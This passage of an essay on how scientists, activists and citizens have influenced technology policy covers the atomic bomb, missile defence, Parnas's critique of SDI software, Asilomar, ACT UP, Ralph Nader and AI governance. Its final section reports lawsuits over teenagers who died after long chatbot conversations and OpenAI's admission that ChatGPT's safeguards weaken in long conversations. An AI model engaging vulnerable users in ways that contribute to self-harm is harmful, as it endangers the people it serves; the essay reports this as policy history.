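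The scientists went to Washington to explain the bomb to congressmen and reporters, and worked with churches, unions and women's groups. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, asked the army to declassify the report as part of the campaign. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill to rival the War Department's, putting civilians in charge of atomic energy. Truman supported McMahon's bill and signed it as the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The law kept strict secrecy and gave the military a formal advisory role, which the scientists had not wanted. Truman also had his own reasons for wanting civilian control of the bomb. But the War Department had expected its bill to pass quickly, and the scientists' campaign is the best explanation of why it didn't.

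Their larger aim, international control, failed. The United States proposed it at the United Nations in 1946 in the Baruch Plan. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a study that attributes the Soviet rejection to a suspicion that the plan would make American dominance permanent.

After the first Soviet test, some physicists, including Lawrence and Edward Teller, urged the government to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In October 1949 the scientific advisers to the new Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against a crash programme. Six of the eight present thought the United States should never build such a weapon. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to renounce it first. All eight also had technical doubts, although they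 gave an all-out effort a better than even chance of success within five years.

In January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design the following year, and the United States tested it in November 1952.

| | Using the bomb, 1945 | Civilian control, 1946 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the critics wanted** | A demonstration or surrender terms first | Civilians in charge of atomic energy | No crash programme |
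| **Who decided** | Truman and a few advisers | Congress and Truman | Truman and a few advisers |
| **What the public knew** | Nothing | Enough to follow the dispute | Little until shortly before the decision |
| **Allies outside physics** | Almost none | Churches, unions, women's groups, senators | A few officials |
| **Result** | Failure | Mostly success | Failure |

Physicists knew as much about nuclear weapons in 1949 as they had in 1946, so expertise doesn't explain why they succeeded in 1946 and failed in 1949. In 1946 they could appeal to the public, and Congress had to vote. They were also asking for something easier, because choosing who ran the laboratories didn't require anyone to give up a weapon. In 1945 and 1949 they were asking a president to hold back a weapon while facing an enemy. Even McMahon, their champion in 1946, pressed hard for the hydrogen bomb.

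Publicity alone would probably not have been enough. In February 1950, twelve physicists, including Hans Bethe, publicly asked the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first, but it made no such promise. *The Early Years of Condensed Matter Physics at Illinois* (2014) records a 1951 open letter to Truman in which members of the University of Illinois physics department protested at the zeal behind the hydrogen bomb programme. The letter had no visible effect either.

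In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Most of the charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives and his dealings with security officers, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. A hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. In June 1954 the commissioners agreed by four to one, just before his contract as an adviser was due to expire. They denied that his opinion of the bomb had counted against him.

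Few scientists believed them. Thirty-eight faculty members at Illinois wrote to the commission that people of "ability and integrity" would hesitate to advise the government if it punished unpopular views. Tomek Korbak's colleagues told him something similar after OpenAI fired him in 2026. In 2022 the US government annulled the decision against Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967.

### Missile defence comes to the suburbs

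In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptor missiles to protect American cities from a small Chinese attack. He admitted that he had only "marginal grounds" for it. Some people joked that it was a defence against Republicans, and Time's *The ABM* attributes the decision at least as much to domestic politics as to foreign threats.

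In *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter of their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel recount that government science advisers had successfully opposed two earlier systems, Nike-Zeus and Nike-X, in private. Practitioners who supported missile defence strayed into policy as readily as those who opposed it. In the Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966), a task force whose members had limited themselves to technical questions nevertheless told the Pentagon that there seemed to be a need to deploy missile defences.

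Bethe and Richard Garwin took the technical case to the public in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Both had unusual authority, since Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos and Garwin had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb. Their argument was easy to follow. Space has no air to slow objects, so a light balloon and a heavy warhead travel along the same path. An attacker can release many cheap decoys with each warhead, and the defender has to shoot at everything or guess which objects are real. Air drag separates the decoys from the warheads only at the very end, when the defender may have less than a minute left. An attacker could also blind the defender's radar with a nuclear explosion.

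The argument relied on physics that anyone could look up, so readers didn't have to trust two men with security clearances. Matt Blaze's test of the Clipper chip later had the same advantage. Bethe was also selective in his criticism. Time reports that he told a Senate subcommittee that Sentinel's components were "well designed", and that he accepted short-range interceptors as a defence for missile silos.

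People who lived near the planned sites had a different objection. They did not want the army to put nuclear weapons next to their homes. Mack, at the University of Washington, wrote to local newspapers and city officials to find out where the sites were, and by early summer 1968 he could tell Representative Brock Adams of Seattle that at least seven of the first ten announced locations were very close to populated areas. Adams put the findings in the Congressional Record. Scientists then spoke at public meetings near Chicago, Boston and other cities, where residents turned out in crowds and put pressure on local politicians.

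In February 1969 the new Nixon administration suspended Sentinel, and on 14 March Nixon announced a replacement, later called Safeguard, that would mainly protect missile silos far from large cities. This gave the residents most of what they wanted but didn't satisfy all the scientists. Six days later the Federation of American Scientists (1969) announced that it would keep opposing the system. That August an amendment to stop Safeguard failed in the Senate after a 50 to 50 split.

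In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors per site. They cut the limit to one site in 1974. The United States finished a single site in North Dakota and shut it down within months. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

*Biography of Hans Albrecht Bethe* notes that many people attribute the treaty to Bethe's work with Garwin. Soviet leaders also had to change their minds, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann gave American scientists some of the credit for that. In *An Interview with Murray Gell-Mann on June 5 2001* (2020), he recalled that the Russians were "gung-ho" for missile defence when he and two colleagues argued against it at a meeting in India. Some of his colleagues then took the argument to Moscow, where it reached a member of the ruling Politburo.

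Gell-Mann was describing his own side's success, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still argued that missile defence was moral. Cost probably mattered too, along with the fear that the other side would build something better. Nixon's officials also argued that Safeguard gave them something to trade. If so, the system the scientists had opposed helped produce the treaty they wanted. The Senate tie is better evidence of the critics' influence. Few senators would have voted against a president's nuclear defence programme ten years earlier, and the scientists had given senators reasons they could repeat.

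*Bridging the Gap* (2021) offers another explanation, that the critics succeeded because physical and social scientists had built a single community around opposing missile defence. Suburban residents who had never heard of that community also contributed to the critics' success.

### Advising in private, objecting in public

Garwin was still advising the White House while he criticised its policies. Confidential advisers see secret material and can sometimes stop a bad idea before anyone has staked a career on it. In return, they have to keep quiet when officials ignore them, and those officials can still tell the public that they consulted the best scientists. Primack and von Hippel thought this gave the executive too much power, and they wanted more scientists to take technical arguments to Congress and the public.

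Their clearest case was the supersonic transport, a planned faster-than-sound airliner. In 1969 Garwin chaired a panel that advised Nixon's government to drop it. The government kept the report confidential and went on asking Congress for money. Garwin testified against the aircraft in 1970, but he used only public information and did not reveal what his panel had written. Congress ended the funding in March 1971. The American Civil Liberties Union had sued for the report on behalf of an officer of Friends of the Earth and a representative of the Sierra Club, and the government released it that August, after Congress had already decided.

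Garwin's approach is attractive because he kept his promise of confidentiality and still told Congress what he thought. It works only if the public evidence is strong enough to make the case by itself. If the decisive fact is secret, the adviser can hint at it and hope people trust her, or disclose it illegally.

Officials can reasonably object that a president needs advisers who will speak frankly, and that he may stop asking people who might testify against him a few months later. In 1973 Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Garwin had belonged to, and many scientists blamed the public disputes over missile defence and the airliner. Later presidents brought science advisers back, but the original committee had advised from inside the White House since the 1950s, so public dissent harmed the advisers who had preferred to argue in private.

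Some scientists both advised the government and protested against its policies. *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023) describes how Brueckner, a physicist, consulted on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos and later held a fundraiser against the Vietnam War with Jane Fonda. It adds that many of his generation were similarly torn between advising and dissenting. Critics inside AI companies face the same choice, but their employers can usually fire them more easily than President Nixon could fire a professor.

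### David Parnas and the software for Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative, which its critics called Star Wars, was meant to do this with sensors and weapons in space and on the ground. Bethe and Garwin, who had opposed earlier missile defence plans, and two other physicists argued in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (1984) that it would probably never protect the whole country and would speed up the arms race.

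The most damaging criticism came from David Parnas, a computer scientist. In May 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of the programme asked him to join a panel on the computing the programme would need. According to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985), the panel had nine members and paid $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter.

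In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) pointed out that he had consulted widely for the military, worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, and never before objected to defence research. This record made him hard to dismiss as a pacifist. By Randall Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers, it also made his objection more informative than one from a lifelong campaigner.

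Parnas began by distinguishing software from most other engineering. If an engineer makes a beam slightly thinner, it becomes slightly weaker, and the mathematics of smooth change lets her predict its strength between two tested thicknesses. But a program moves between separate states, and one wrong digit can make it do something completely different. To be sure a program works by testing alone, someone would have to try every state. A program with only 100 independent yes-or-no values has about 10³⁰ possible states, so checking a billion of them every second would take around 40 trillion years.

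Programmers cope with errors by testing software under realistic conditions and then fixing it in use. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam, and the navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter. Missile defence software could not be tested or fixed this way. Its programmers would have to guess what Soviet warheads and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. Some of the computers and sensors might be destroyed before they could respond. Nobody could stage a full nuclear attack to test the system, and the battle would be too short to find and fix bugs. Parnas concluded that people could never have enough confidence in the system to stop relying on nuclear weapons.

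The rest of the panel disagreed. After 17 days of meetings that summer, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the necessary hardware and software could be built with technology that could be ready in several years. But the panel accepted part of his case. It called battle management the "paramount" problem of strategic defence, and rejected the plan to design the weapons first and write software for them afterwards. It preferred a system of many loosely connected parts that could fight mostly on their own, so that engineers could test a few and infer how the whole would perform.

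That is a serious answer to the complaint about testing, although tests of a few parts still couldn't reveal what a real enemy would do. The two sides also held the system to different standards. The panel didn't expect the first versions to be nearly perfect, and thought a defence would be useful if it left Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. Parnas judged the system by Reagan's promise, which it could fail to meet even if it satisfied the panel. In a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, he was still complaining that the public was being misled, and a voter who had heard only Reagan's speech would have had good reason to agree.

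Congress asked its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to examine the software. In *SDI* (1988), the agency found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war, and defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of performance. Officials running the programme answered that the problems were manageable and that the military had deployed other systems without testing them completely.

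The agency's advisers included Parnas and Garwin, but also Charles Seitz, who had put together the rival panel's report, and executives from defence companies. Unlike Parnas or the panel, the agency both had access to classified material and was independent of the Pentagon. Even so, it spent months negotiating over what it could publish, and the Defense Department refused to clear the last three chapters. The Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure* took the agency's finding as another sign that the more closely outsiders examined the project, the less they thought of it.

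Computer scientists never reached the rough agreement that physicists did. *Statement on SDI* (1985) quotes the journal *Science* on the controversy that the resignation exposed. Some supporters of the programme accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence. In *Speaking as scientists*, Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of the dispute, writes that physicists could appeal to laws of nature, while computing experts were arguing about complex systems and how people build them, and were split between theorists and practitioners. Kanakia, in *Who Speaks for Science?*, reports Slayton's finding that officials in the 1960s had easily dismissed similar warnings from computer professionals as pessimism. By 1985 the profession had more standing, and the resignation made the front page.

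Thousands of academics also pledged not to take money from the programme. In the pledge, which appears in *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010), they warned that opponents of the programme who took part would lend it political support. They could withhold their endorsement, but most of the programme's money went to defence contractors and weapons laboratories.

The Reagan Library's (1985) index to a file from September 1985 lists Parnas's letter among the papers of Jack Matlock, who was on the National Security Council staff. So Parnas's argument had reached the White House, though the listing doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind. Congress kept funding the programme, but with less than Reagan asked for. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and two years later the Clinton administration ended the programme and turned to smaller defences. Nobody has built the system Parnas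 criticised, so his prediction remains untested.

### The biologists' moratorium

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread.

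In a letter published in *Science* in July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers better. One kind might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the recombinant DNA technique. They were postponing their own work when it could have made them famous, and laboratories around the world apparently followed their example.

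They also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 140 people attended. Most were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists, and almost nobody represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near laboratories. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of human beings, the subjects that worried many outsiders most.

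After three and a half days, most participants agreed that work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good practice, riskier ones required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside, and a few would have to wait.

*Bridging the Gap* treats Asilomar as an example of what a field can do when it comes together. The field came together partly because the organisers had excluded the hardest questions. Excluding them was sensible for a meeting of less than a week, but it let the biologists define the problem before anyone else had a say. Eryk Salvaggio makes the same complaint about AI policy meetings.

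In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned these ideas into guidelines with four levels of containment, P1 to P4. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. The route from the scientists' letter to the guidelines is unusually easy to trace, because the scientists had used the letter to ask the NIH for guidelines, and people from Asilomar helped to draft them. But the guidelines didn't bind private companies that took no federal money, such as Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded two months earlier.

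The feared epidemics never came. The precautions probably don't explain this, because the NIH began loosening its rules within a few years, and researchers have since done enormous numbers of such experiments without a known disaster of the kind the letter described. Watson soon regretted signing the letter. But nobody could have known in 1974 how the experiments would turn out, and it was worth delaying a few types of them for some months to find out more.

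### Eight citizens of Cambridge

When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, some of its own biologists objected, notably Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate. They took the dispute to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been feuding with Harvard for years and was happy to hold a public hearing. In July 1976 the city council asked for a three-month pause in the riskier research, and it later extended the pause. The city then set up a review board of local residents to advise it.

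None of the board's eight citizen members worked with recombinant DNA. The chairman, Daniel Hayes, ran a heating-oil business and had once been mayor. The others included a nun who worked in a hospital, a doctor, a structural engineer, a community activist and Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science. They met for roughly 100 hours over about four months, visited laboratories, questioned scientists from both sides, and held a mock trial in which the two sides argued and cross-examined each other.

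In January 1977 the Cambridge citizens' review board unanimously recommended allowing recombinant DNA research, with stricter conditions than the NIH had set. The board wanted laboratories to check whether their bacteria were resistant to common antibiotics, to monitor for escapes, and to include a community representative on their safety committees. It also wanted the rules to cover every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for it, which the federal guidelines did not do. The city council passed an ordinance along these lines in February.

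Many biologists had feared that frightened amateurs would ban their work, but the amateurs reached nearly the same verdict as Asilomar and added some practical safeguards that the specialists had missed or hadn't wanted. They needed four months to understand the dispute, whereas Harry Collins spent more than thirty years learning to pass for a gravitational-wave physicist. Their task was easier because they had only one local question to settle, and scientists on both sides were eager to explain the subject and point out each other's mistakes. A similar board would have learned much less about the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

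The ordinance doesn't seem to have driven the industry away. Biogen and other biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge. Executives may have preferred a town with clear rules to one where the rules were still in dispute, though the two great universities there presumably mattered more.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People who study AI policy draw on these precedents. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) mentions a study by Katja Grace that found parallels between Asilomar and worries about AI, including new kinds of risk and complicated reasoning about them. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works repeatedly acknowledge large differences between the two fields, such as that software is harder to monitor than uranium and that AI changes quickly.

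In 1945 and 1949 the state owned the weapons programme, so the president could have stopped it alone. AI companies compete with each other, so if one chief executive agrees with a critic, rivals can carry on. The recombinant DNA moratorium is a closer parallel, because laboratories in several countries were racing to publish. But a biologist who waited seven months along with everyone else lost little, while an AI company that waits may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't.

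Public funding also gave critics leverage that they mostly lack now. The NIH could enforce its guidelines without a new law because laboratories depended on its grants. Congress could refuse to pay for Safeguard or an airliner. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a hostile committee can't defund them in the same way.

The scientific communities were small, too. About 140 people could meet at Asilomar and speak for most of the important laboratories, and Szilard could collect signatures in person from colleagues where he worked. *Pacing the Frontier* had more than a thousand signatories in July 2026, but they were still a small part of the workforce at their companies. Managers at those companies also had to worry about competition law if they agreed with other companies to slow down.

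Secrecy restricts AI critics less than earlier scientists in some ways and more in others. Szilard risked prison under the Espionage Act, while an AI researcher usually risks her job, her equity or a lawsuit. But Bethe and Garwin could explain decoys using public physics, whereas the design of a frontier model is often a trade secret that critics can't discuss at all. The government also knew the secrets it classified, and Congress could hire its own cleared experts to check the Pentagon's claims, but officials may not know what an AI company has found in its own tests.

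AI has also had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. By the end of 1945 nobody needed persuading that nuclear weapons were dangerous, so the scientists could argue about what to do. People still disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face, which harmed computer systems and killed nobody, hasn't settled the question.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite such differences, because it can also show what won't work for AI. One of her examples is the researcher Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies got the project's secrets out even from Los Alamos, so Ord warns AI developers not to put off safety work until the last moment in the belief that secrecy will preserve their lead. His warning applies if rivals want to copy AI, even if AI is otherwise unlike a bomb.

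She also notes, as these authors admit, that history happened only once and the surviving records may be biased. Both problems affect the disputes discussed here. Historians remember Franck, Parnas and Berg because their warnings were dramatic or their subjects became important. A scientist who warned about something in 1950, was wrong, and went back to work probably left no record except a letter in an archive.

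## How people without technical practice have changed technologies

A city council appointed the eight Cambridge residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research, and scientists were eager to explain the subject to them. Most people without technical training have to fight to be included. Practitioners sometimes say that such people can affect only how the public feels about scientists' and engineers' work, not how they do it.

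In the United States, people without technical practice have changed how technologies are tested and regulated. People with AIDS and their friends learned the science and used it to change how researchers test drugs. Ralph Nader, a lawyer, used publicity and Congress to help bring car design under federal law. More recently, parents whose children died after long conversations with chatbots have described what happened, and California has passed two laws in response.

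### Learning to read a drug trial

In 1987 the only approved drug against the AIDS virus was AZT, which was toxic and did not cure the disease. A new drug normally had to go through three phases of trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided whether doctors could prescribe it. Phase I tested whether the drug was safe enough to study further. Later phases tested whether it worked, often by giving some patients the drug and others a placebo. Until the FDA approved a drug, patients who couldn't get into a trial usually had no legal way to get it, and many of them expected to die before the trials finished.

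In 1987 activists in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, and other cities soon had chapters. *Impure Science*, by the sociologist Steven Epstein (1996), describes the members who challenged how drug trials were run. Most of the leading members had no scientific training. Mark Harrington, who wrote scripts for a film company, stayed up one night listing all the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, took home a foot-high stack of papers about a single drug and didn't understand a word. After about ten readings she decided that medicine was a subculture like surfing, and that she just had to learn the lingo.

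ACT UP activists in New York learned in the opposite order from medical students. They began with the plan for one trial, worked back to how the drug was supposed to act, and then to the biology of the virus. They also studied how companies and agencies made decisions. Iris Long, who had been a pharmaceutical chemist for 20 years, taught new recruits. Louis Lasagna, an authority on clinical trials, chaired a government review at which ACT UP testified in 1989. He said the New Yorkers "must have read everything I ever wrote".

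AIDS activists made mistakes as they learned. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein 1995), the virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Mark Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. Richman later called Harrington a very sophisticated contributor.

Within a few years, the activists acquired the interactional expertise that had taken Harry Collins decades to develop. But they were unusual outsiders. In a survey of 413 members of the New York chapter, 80% were men, 78% were white, and 35% had done postgraduate study. Although few knew any virology, many knew how to study a difficult subject and argue with professors.

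### What the activists asked for

Researchers had a serious reason for keeping experimental drugs inside trials. They feared that if anyone could get a drug, nobody would volunteer for a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and doctors would never find out what worked.

Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco organisation Project Inform, reversed this argument in a 1988 speech to infectious disease specialists. Because trials were the only way to get a drug, he said, patients were cheating and even bribing their way into them. Once enrolled, they took other drugs in secret, shared their pills with other participants so that nobody got only placebo, and dropped out if they discovered they were on placebo. He argued that strict rules were ruining the data they were meant to protect, and that if patients had another way to get the drugs, those who still volunteered would be more likely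 to follow the rules.

This argument was about how patients behave, which patients knew more about than researchers did. The activists also took sides in an old dispute among doctors. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein of Yale had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use very similar patients under tight control, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the mixed patients and messy conditions of everyday practice. John James, a former computer programmer who edited a newsletter on AIDS treatments, told his readers about the distinction. Activists who wanted looser rules could then cite a respected body of medical opinion.

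On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand people protested at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested 200 of them. The activists wanted patients to have access to drugs as soon as Phase I trials showed the drugs were safe. They wanted researchers to stop using placebos and to let people in trials take medicines that prevented pneumonia and other infections. They also wanted trials to admit women, people of colour, drug users and people with haemophilia, and insurers to pay for experimental drugs. When their negotiators met officials two weeks later, they focused on about five issues and did not use street theatre.

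New York activists, including Jim Eigo, devised a "parallel track" on which AIDS patients who couldn't join a drug trial would get the drug free while the trial went on. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, endorsed it in June 1989. He told The New York Times that he had changed his mind and no longer thought it necessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to get people into trials. His statement is the best evidence of the activists' influence. Dür's tests for influence require a documented route from critic to decision, and Fauci, who made the decision, described being persuaded.

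Also in 1989, the FDA approved an inhaled drug against pneumonia based only on data from trials that local doctors and patients' groups had run in New York and San Francisco. It had never before relied solely on such research.

The activists then pressed the FDA to approve drugs sooner by accepting a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Proving that a drug keeps people alive takes years, but a blood test can show within months whether a patient has more CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In July 1991 an FDA committee voted five to two for ddI, largely on the basis of CD4 counts, and the agency approved it. The next year the agency approved a similar drug, ddC, under a new procedure called accelerated approval, on condition that the manufacturer complete further studies.

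Deborah Cotton of Harvard Medical School voted against both drugs. She feared that patients would have many approved drugs and no way to tell which ones worked. A completed trial soon supported the decision to approve ddI. But in 1993 a large British and French trial found that people who started AZT early had higher CD4 counts but did not live longer, so Cotton was right to distrust CD4 counts as a marker.

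The activists' push for faster drug approvals also suited powerful groups. Drug companies, The Wall Street Journal, conservative think tanks and many in the Reagan administration already wanted weaker drug regulation, so patients might well have got faster approvals without ACT UP. But pressure for deregulation doesn't explain why trials began to accept a wider range of patients and to let them take other medicines. Grossman argues in *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America’s Drug Constitution* that the activists permanently changed how the FDA interprets drug law for critical illnesses.

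They had bargaining power that few outside critics have, because researchers can't run a trial unless patients agree to join and take the pills they are assigned. AI developers don't need volunteers to train a model.

### Seats at the table, and a split

As approvals got easier, activists noticed that few new drugs were reaching the FDA. Researchers on the committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the government's network for testing treatments, were making the important choices before that stage. *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* demanded full voting members from the AIDS community on every body that made such decisions, and listed those bodies.

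Many researchers hated the idea. One asked how they could have a serious discussion about a promising drug with someone in the room who thought his own favourite was "the greatest thing since sliced bread". Members of ACT UP gatecrashed a meeting in late 1989, and in May 1990 a thousand people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health. Fauci then opened the meetings and gave 22 community representatives regular seats on committees.

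By then the activists who understood trials were drifting away from those who didn't. The women's caucus in New York was fighting the government over its definition of AIDS, which left out illnesses that only women got, so some dying women couldn't claim benefits. Caucus members had to occupy an official's office to get a meeting, while men from the chapter's treatment committee met the same officials routinely. In December 1990, at the end of a conference on women and HIV, three of the women ran into some of the men, who were on their way to a social event with those officials.

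Some of the women proposed that nobody from ACT UP meet government officials for six months. Harrington couldn't believe that activists wanted to give up the access they had spent years demanding. He and the core of the treatment committee left and founded the Treatment Action Group. The San Francisco chapter also split, between people who wanted "drugs into bodies" and people who wanted to fight inequality throughout the health system. Gilbert Elbaz, who studied the New York chapter, called the two kinds of member "lay experts" and "lay lay" activists.

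The lay experts' opinions changed too. Several who had attacked strict trials came to want them, because they still didn't know which drugs worked. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group angered other activists by asking the FDA to insist on a large trial before approving saquinavir, one of a promising new class of drugs. Some people suspected that researchers had won over the activists who wanted stricter trials. Epstein found little or no evidence of that, and these activists may have learned why researchers wanted control groups. Patients suffer from bad data as well as from slow approvals. In Bunk's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, a veteran of the 1988 protest objects to groups that now cite the protest to argue for still looser rules.

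### Ralph Nader reads the engineers' papers

Nader, who had trained as a lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He blamed accidents on the design of cars, while carmakers usually blamed drivers. His most famous example was the Chevrolet Corvair, made by General Motors (GM). In early Corvairs, each rear wheel swung up and down on its own half of the axle. In a hard turn, the outer wheel could tuck under the car, which might then spin or roll over.

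Nader learned this from patents and technical papers. A GM engineer, Maurice Olley, had described the danger of this type of axle in a patent in the 1950s. Another engineer, Charles Rubly, had told fellow engineers in 1960 that Chevrolet left a stabilising bar off the front of the Corvair partly because the slight improvement didn't justify the cost. Nader also drew on the work of lawyers who were suing GM for injured drivers.

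Nader also took his broader argument from others. Doctors and crash researchers had been saying since the 1940s that injuries often come from a second collision, when people hit the inside of the car, and that designers could make this collision less deadly. Nader therefore depended on practitioners for nearly all his technical claims. He added the idea that the companies were responsible, and he presented it to people who didn't read engineering journals.

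The book got little attention at first. Nader was already an unpaid consultant to a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff and testified to it in February 1966, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). That month GM had private detectives follow him and look for information that would discredit him. The press soon reported that someone was tailing him, and in March GM admitted that it had ordered an investigation. The company called the inquiry "routine" and said it had wanted to know whether Nader represented people suing over the Corvair, Daugherty writes. Anyone could understand why a company shouldn't spy on a witness, even though few voters could judge an axle. Ribicoff summoned GM's president, James Roche, who apologised at a hearing on 22 March, and the book became a bestseller.

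The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law that September. People often credit Nader with it, but the dates suggest that others contributed a lot. President Johnson supported action on road safety in his State of the Union address in January, and on 2 March he asked Congress for a $700 million traffic safety act, as a University of Delaware history of the law recounts. GM hadn't yet admitted that it was responsible for the detectives, so Congress would probably have passed something anyway. But Johnson's draft only allowed the government to set safety standards for cars, while the final act required it to, and the scandal is a plausible reason the industry couldn't keep the weaker version.

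Nader's case against the Corvair was weaker. GM had improved the suspension for 1964 and redesigned it for 1965, before the book came out. In 1972 the new federal safety agency reported that, in tests against similar cars, the early model showed no abnormal tendency to go out of control or roll over. Nader rejected the report. But the case for seat belts and collapsible steering columns never depended on the Corvair, so Nader could be right about what Congress should do even if he was wrong about his best-known example.

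### Parents who sued

Many of the parents who sued chatbot companies had their children's conversations saved on a phone or in an account, though they lacked the activists' years of study and Nader's engineering papers. Unlike an employee with a damaging memo, they could publish what they had without breaking any contract.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. She sued the company that October. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT.

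| Date | What happened | Link to the families |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues. Character.AI announces protections for users under 18 the same day. | Timing, and the company offered its condolences and pointed to the changes in one message |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue. Days later, Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers. | Timing |
| August–September 2025 | The Raines sue. OpenAI promises parental controls and introduces them within five weeks. | Timing, and on the day of the suit OpenAI wrote about recent "heartbreaking cases" |
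| 16 September 2025 | Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother testify to a Senate subcommittee. Hours earlier, OpenAI announces plans to estimate users' ages. | Timing |
| 13 October 2025 | California enacts SB 243, on companion chatbots. | Documented: Garcia campaigned for it with its author, Senator Steve Padilla |
| October–November 2025 | Character.AI stops open-ended chats for users under 18. | Partly documented: the company cited news reports and questions from regulators |
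| 10 September 2026 | California enacts SB 1119, "Adam's Law". | Documented: lawmakers named it after Adam Raine |

The companies' changes followed the lawsuits so closely and so often that coincidence seems unlikely. But parental controls take more than a day to build, so the companies must have started some of this work earlier, and a lawsuit may have affected only when they announced it. OpenAI also faced questions from the Federal Trade Commission that September. The lawsuits, press coverage and regulators' questions reinforced one another, and nobody outside the companies can separate their effects.

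In the same post that mentioned the heartbreaking cases, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines, who had the record of a very long conversation but no way to test the model's training, were alleging something close to this.

SB 243 came into force on 1 January 2026. It required operators of companion chatbots to tell people they were talking to a machine if they might otherwise think it was human, and to have a procedure for users who mentioned suicide. If an operator knew that a user was a child, it also had to take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the child every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation could sue. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. The families' testimony was less than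 a month old and had been widely reported, but it wasn't enough to get the stricter bill enacted.

Eleven months later he signed Adam's Law, which is much tougher than SB 243. It replaces the earlier duties towards minors with a longer list, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Operators must find out users' ages or treat everyone as a child. For children, the chatbot must by default stop after an hour of continuous use or two hours in a day, send no push notifications, and, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over, keep no memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also undergo independent child safety audits, a requirement that Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* calls the first of its kind in the country.

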